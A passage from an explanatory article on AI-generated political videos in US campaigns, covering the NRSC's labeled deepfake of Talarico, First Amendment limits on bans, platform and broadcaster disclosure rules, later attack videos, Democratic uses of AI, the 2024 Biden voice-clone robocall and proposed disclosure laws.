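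Strict bans face a constitutional problem because the First Amendment protects much false and unpleasant political speech. In August 2025, federal judge John Mendez struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on First Amendment grounds, after the maker of a parody ad about Kamala Harris sued. The NRSC would have an even stronger argument against such a law, since its video carried an AI label and mostly quoted Talarico's real posts. Disclosure laws restrict speech less, but a label large enough to be effective can dominate a short ad, and courts may object to that too.

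Technology companies can set rules that a government could not. Google began requiring disclosure of realistic AI content in election ads in November 2023, and Meta did the same for political ads in January 2024. Rules for paid ads may not cover a video that a committee posts on its own account, and a company still has to decide whether a faint label in the corner is enough. Federal law bars television stations from censoring candidates' own ads, but they may refuse ads from outside groups. When Ossoff demanded that the beauty-treatment ad "come down immediately", a station could have agreed because the ad came from an outside group, the Senate Leadership Fund.

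### What followed, and the Democrats' own videos

Weissman called on the NRSC to take the Talarico video down. Senator Andy Kim, who supports using AI for constituent services, called such deepfakes "dangerous and wrong" and asked for protections for all Americans, not just politicians. Sarah Kreps of Cornell, who had tested AI-written letters on state legislators, told Dale that campaigns were starting to use synthetic media openly, provided they told viewers what they were seeing. She expected it to become routine in both parties because rivals feel pressure to copy each new tactic.

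More videos of Talarico followed. In June a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-assisted attacks on him over several days, including one in which he sings in a dress, according to PolitiFact. In September, Paxton's Bible ad took the idea of a non-binary God from the post in the NRSC's video and turned it into fake scripture. Voters who had heard the real line in March might have found the invented one easier to believe. Talarico nonetheless became the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988, according to *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026).

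Democrats made AI videos too, but the better-known ones from this period mostly differed in kind from the Talarico video. Gavin Newsom posted one of President Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs. It showed an invented event and was made without their consent, but it was plainly satire. Andrew Cuomo, a former Democrat running as an independent in New York's mayoral race, used AI to show himself as a subway conductor and a window washer, which raises no question of consent. According to Axios, a Maryland ad for the Democrat Harry Dunn included AI-generated men in suits marked "Crypto" and "AIPAC", after the pro-Israel lobbying group. The ad was not a deepfake, because the men did not depict anyone in particular.

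The worst Democratic example dates from 2024, when a consultant working for Representative Dean Phillips's presidential campaign hired someone to clone President Biden's voice for a robocall urging New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Biden had not agreed to it, the words were invented, and the call did not disclose the use of AI. Talarico had not agreed to his video either, but most of its words were his and it carried a label. The robocall could also have led people to miss their chance to vote.

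In June 2026 Axios reported that Democrats wanted to require disclosure if they won back Congress. They take control of the Senate in January 2027. A law that only required an AI label would not have changed the Talarico video, which already had one. To change the video, a law would have to specify how large the label must be and how long it must stay on screen, and even then the NRSC could keep the 30 words that Talarico never said.
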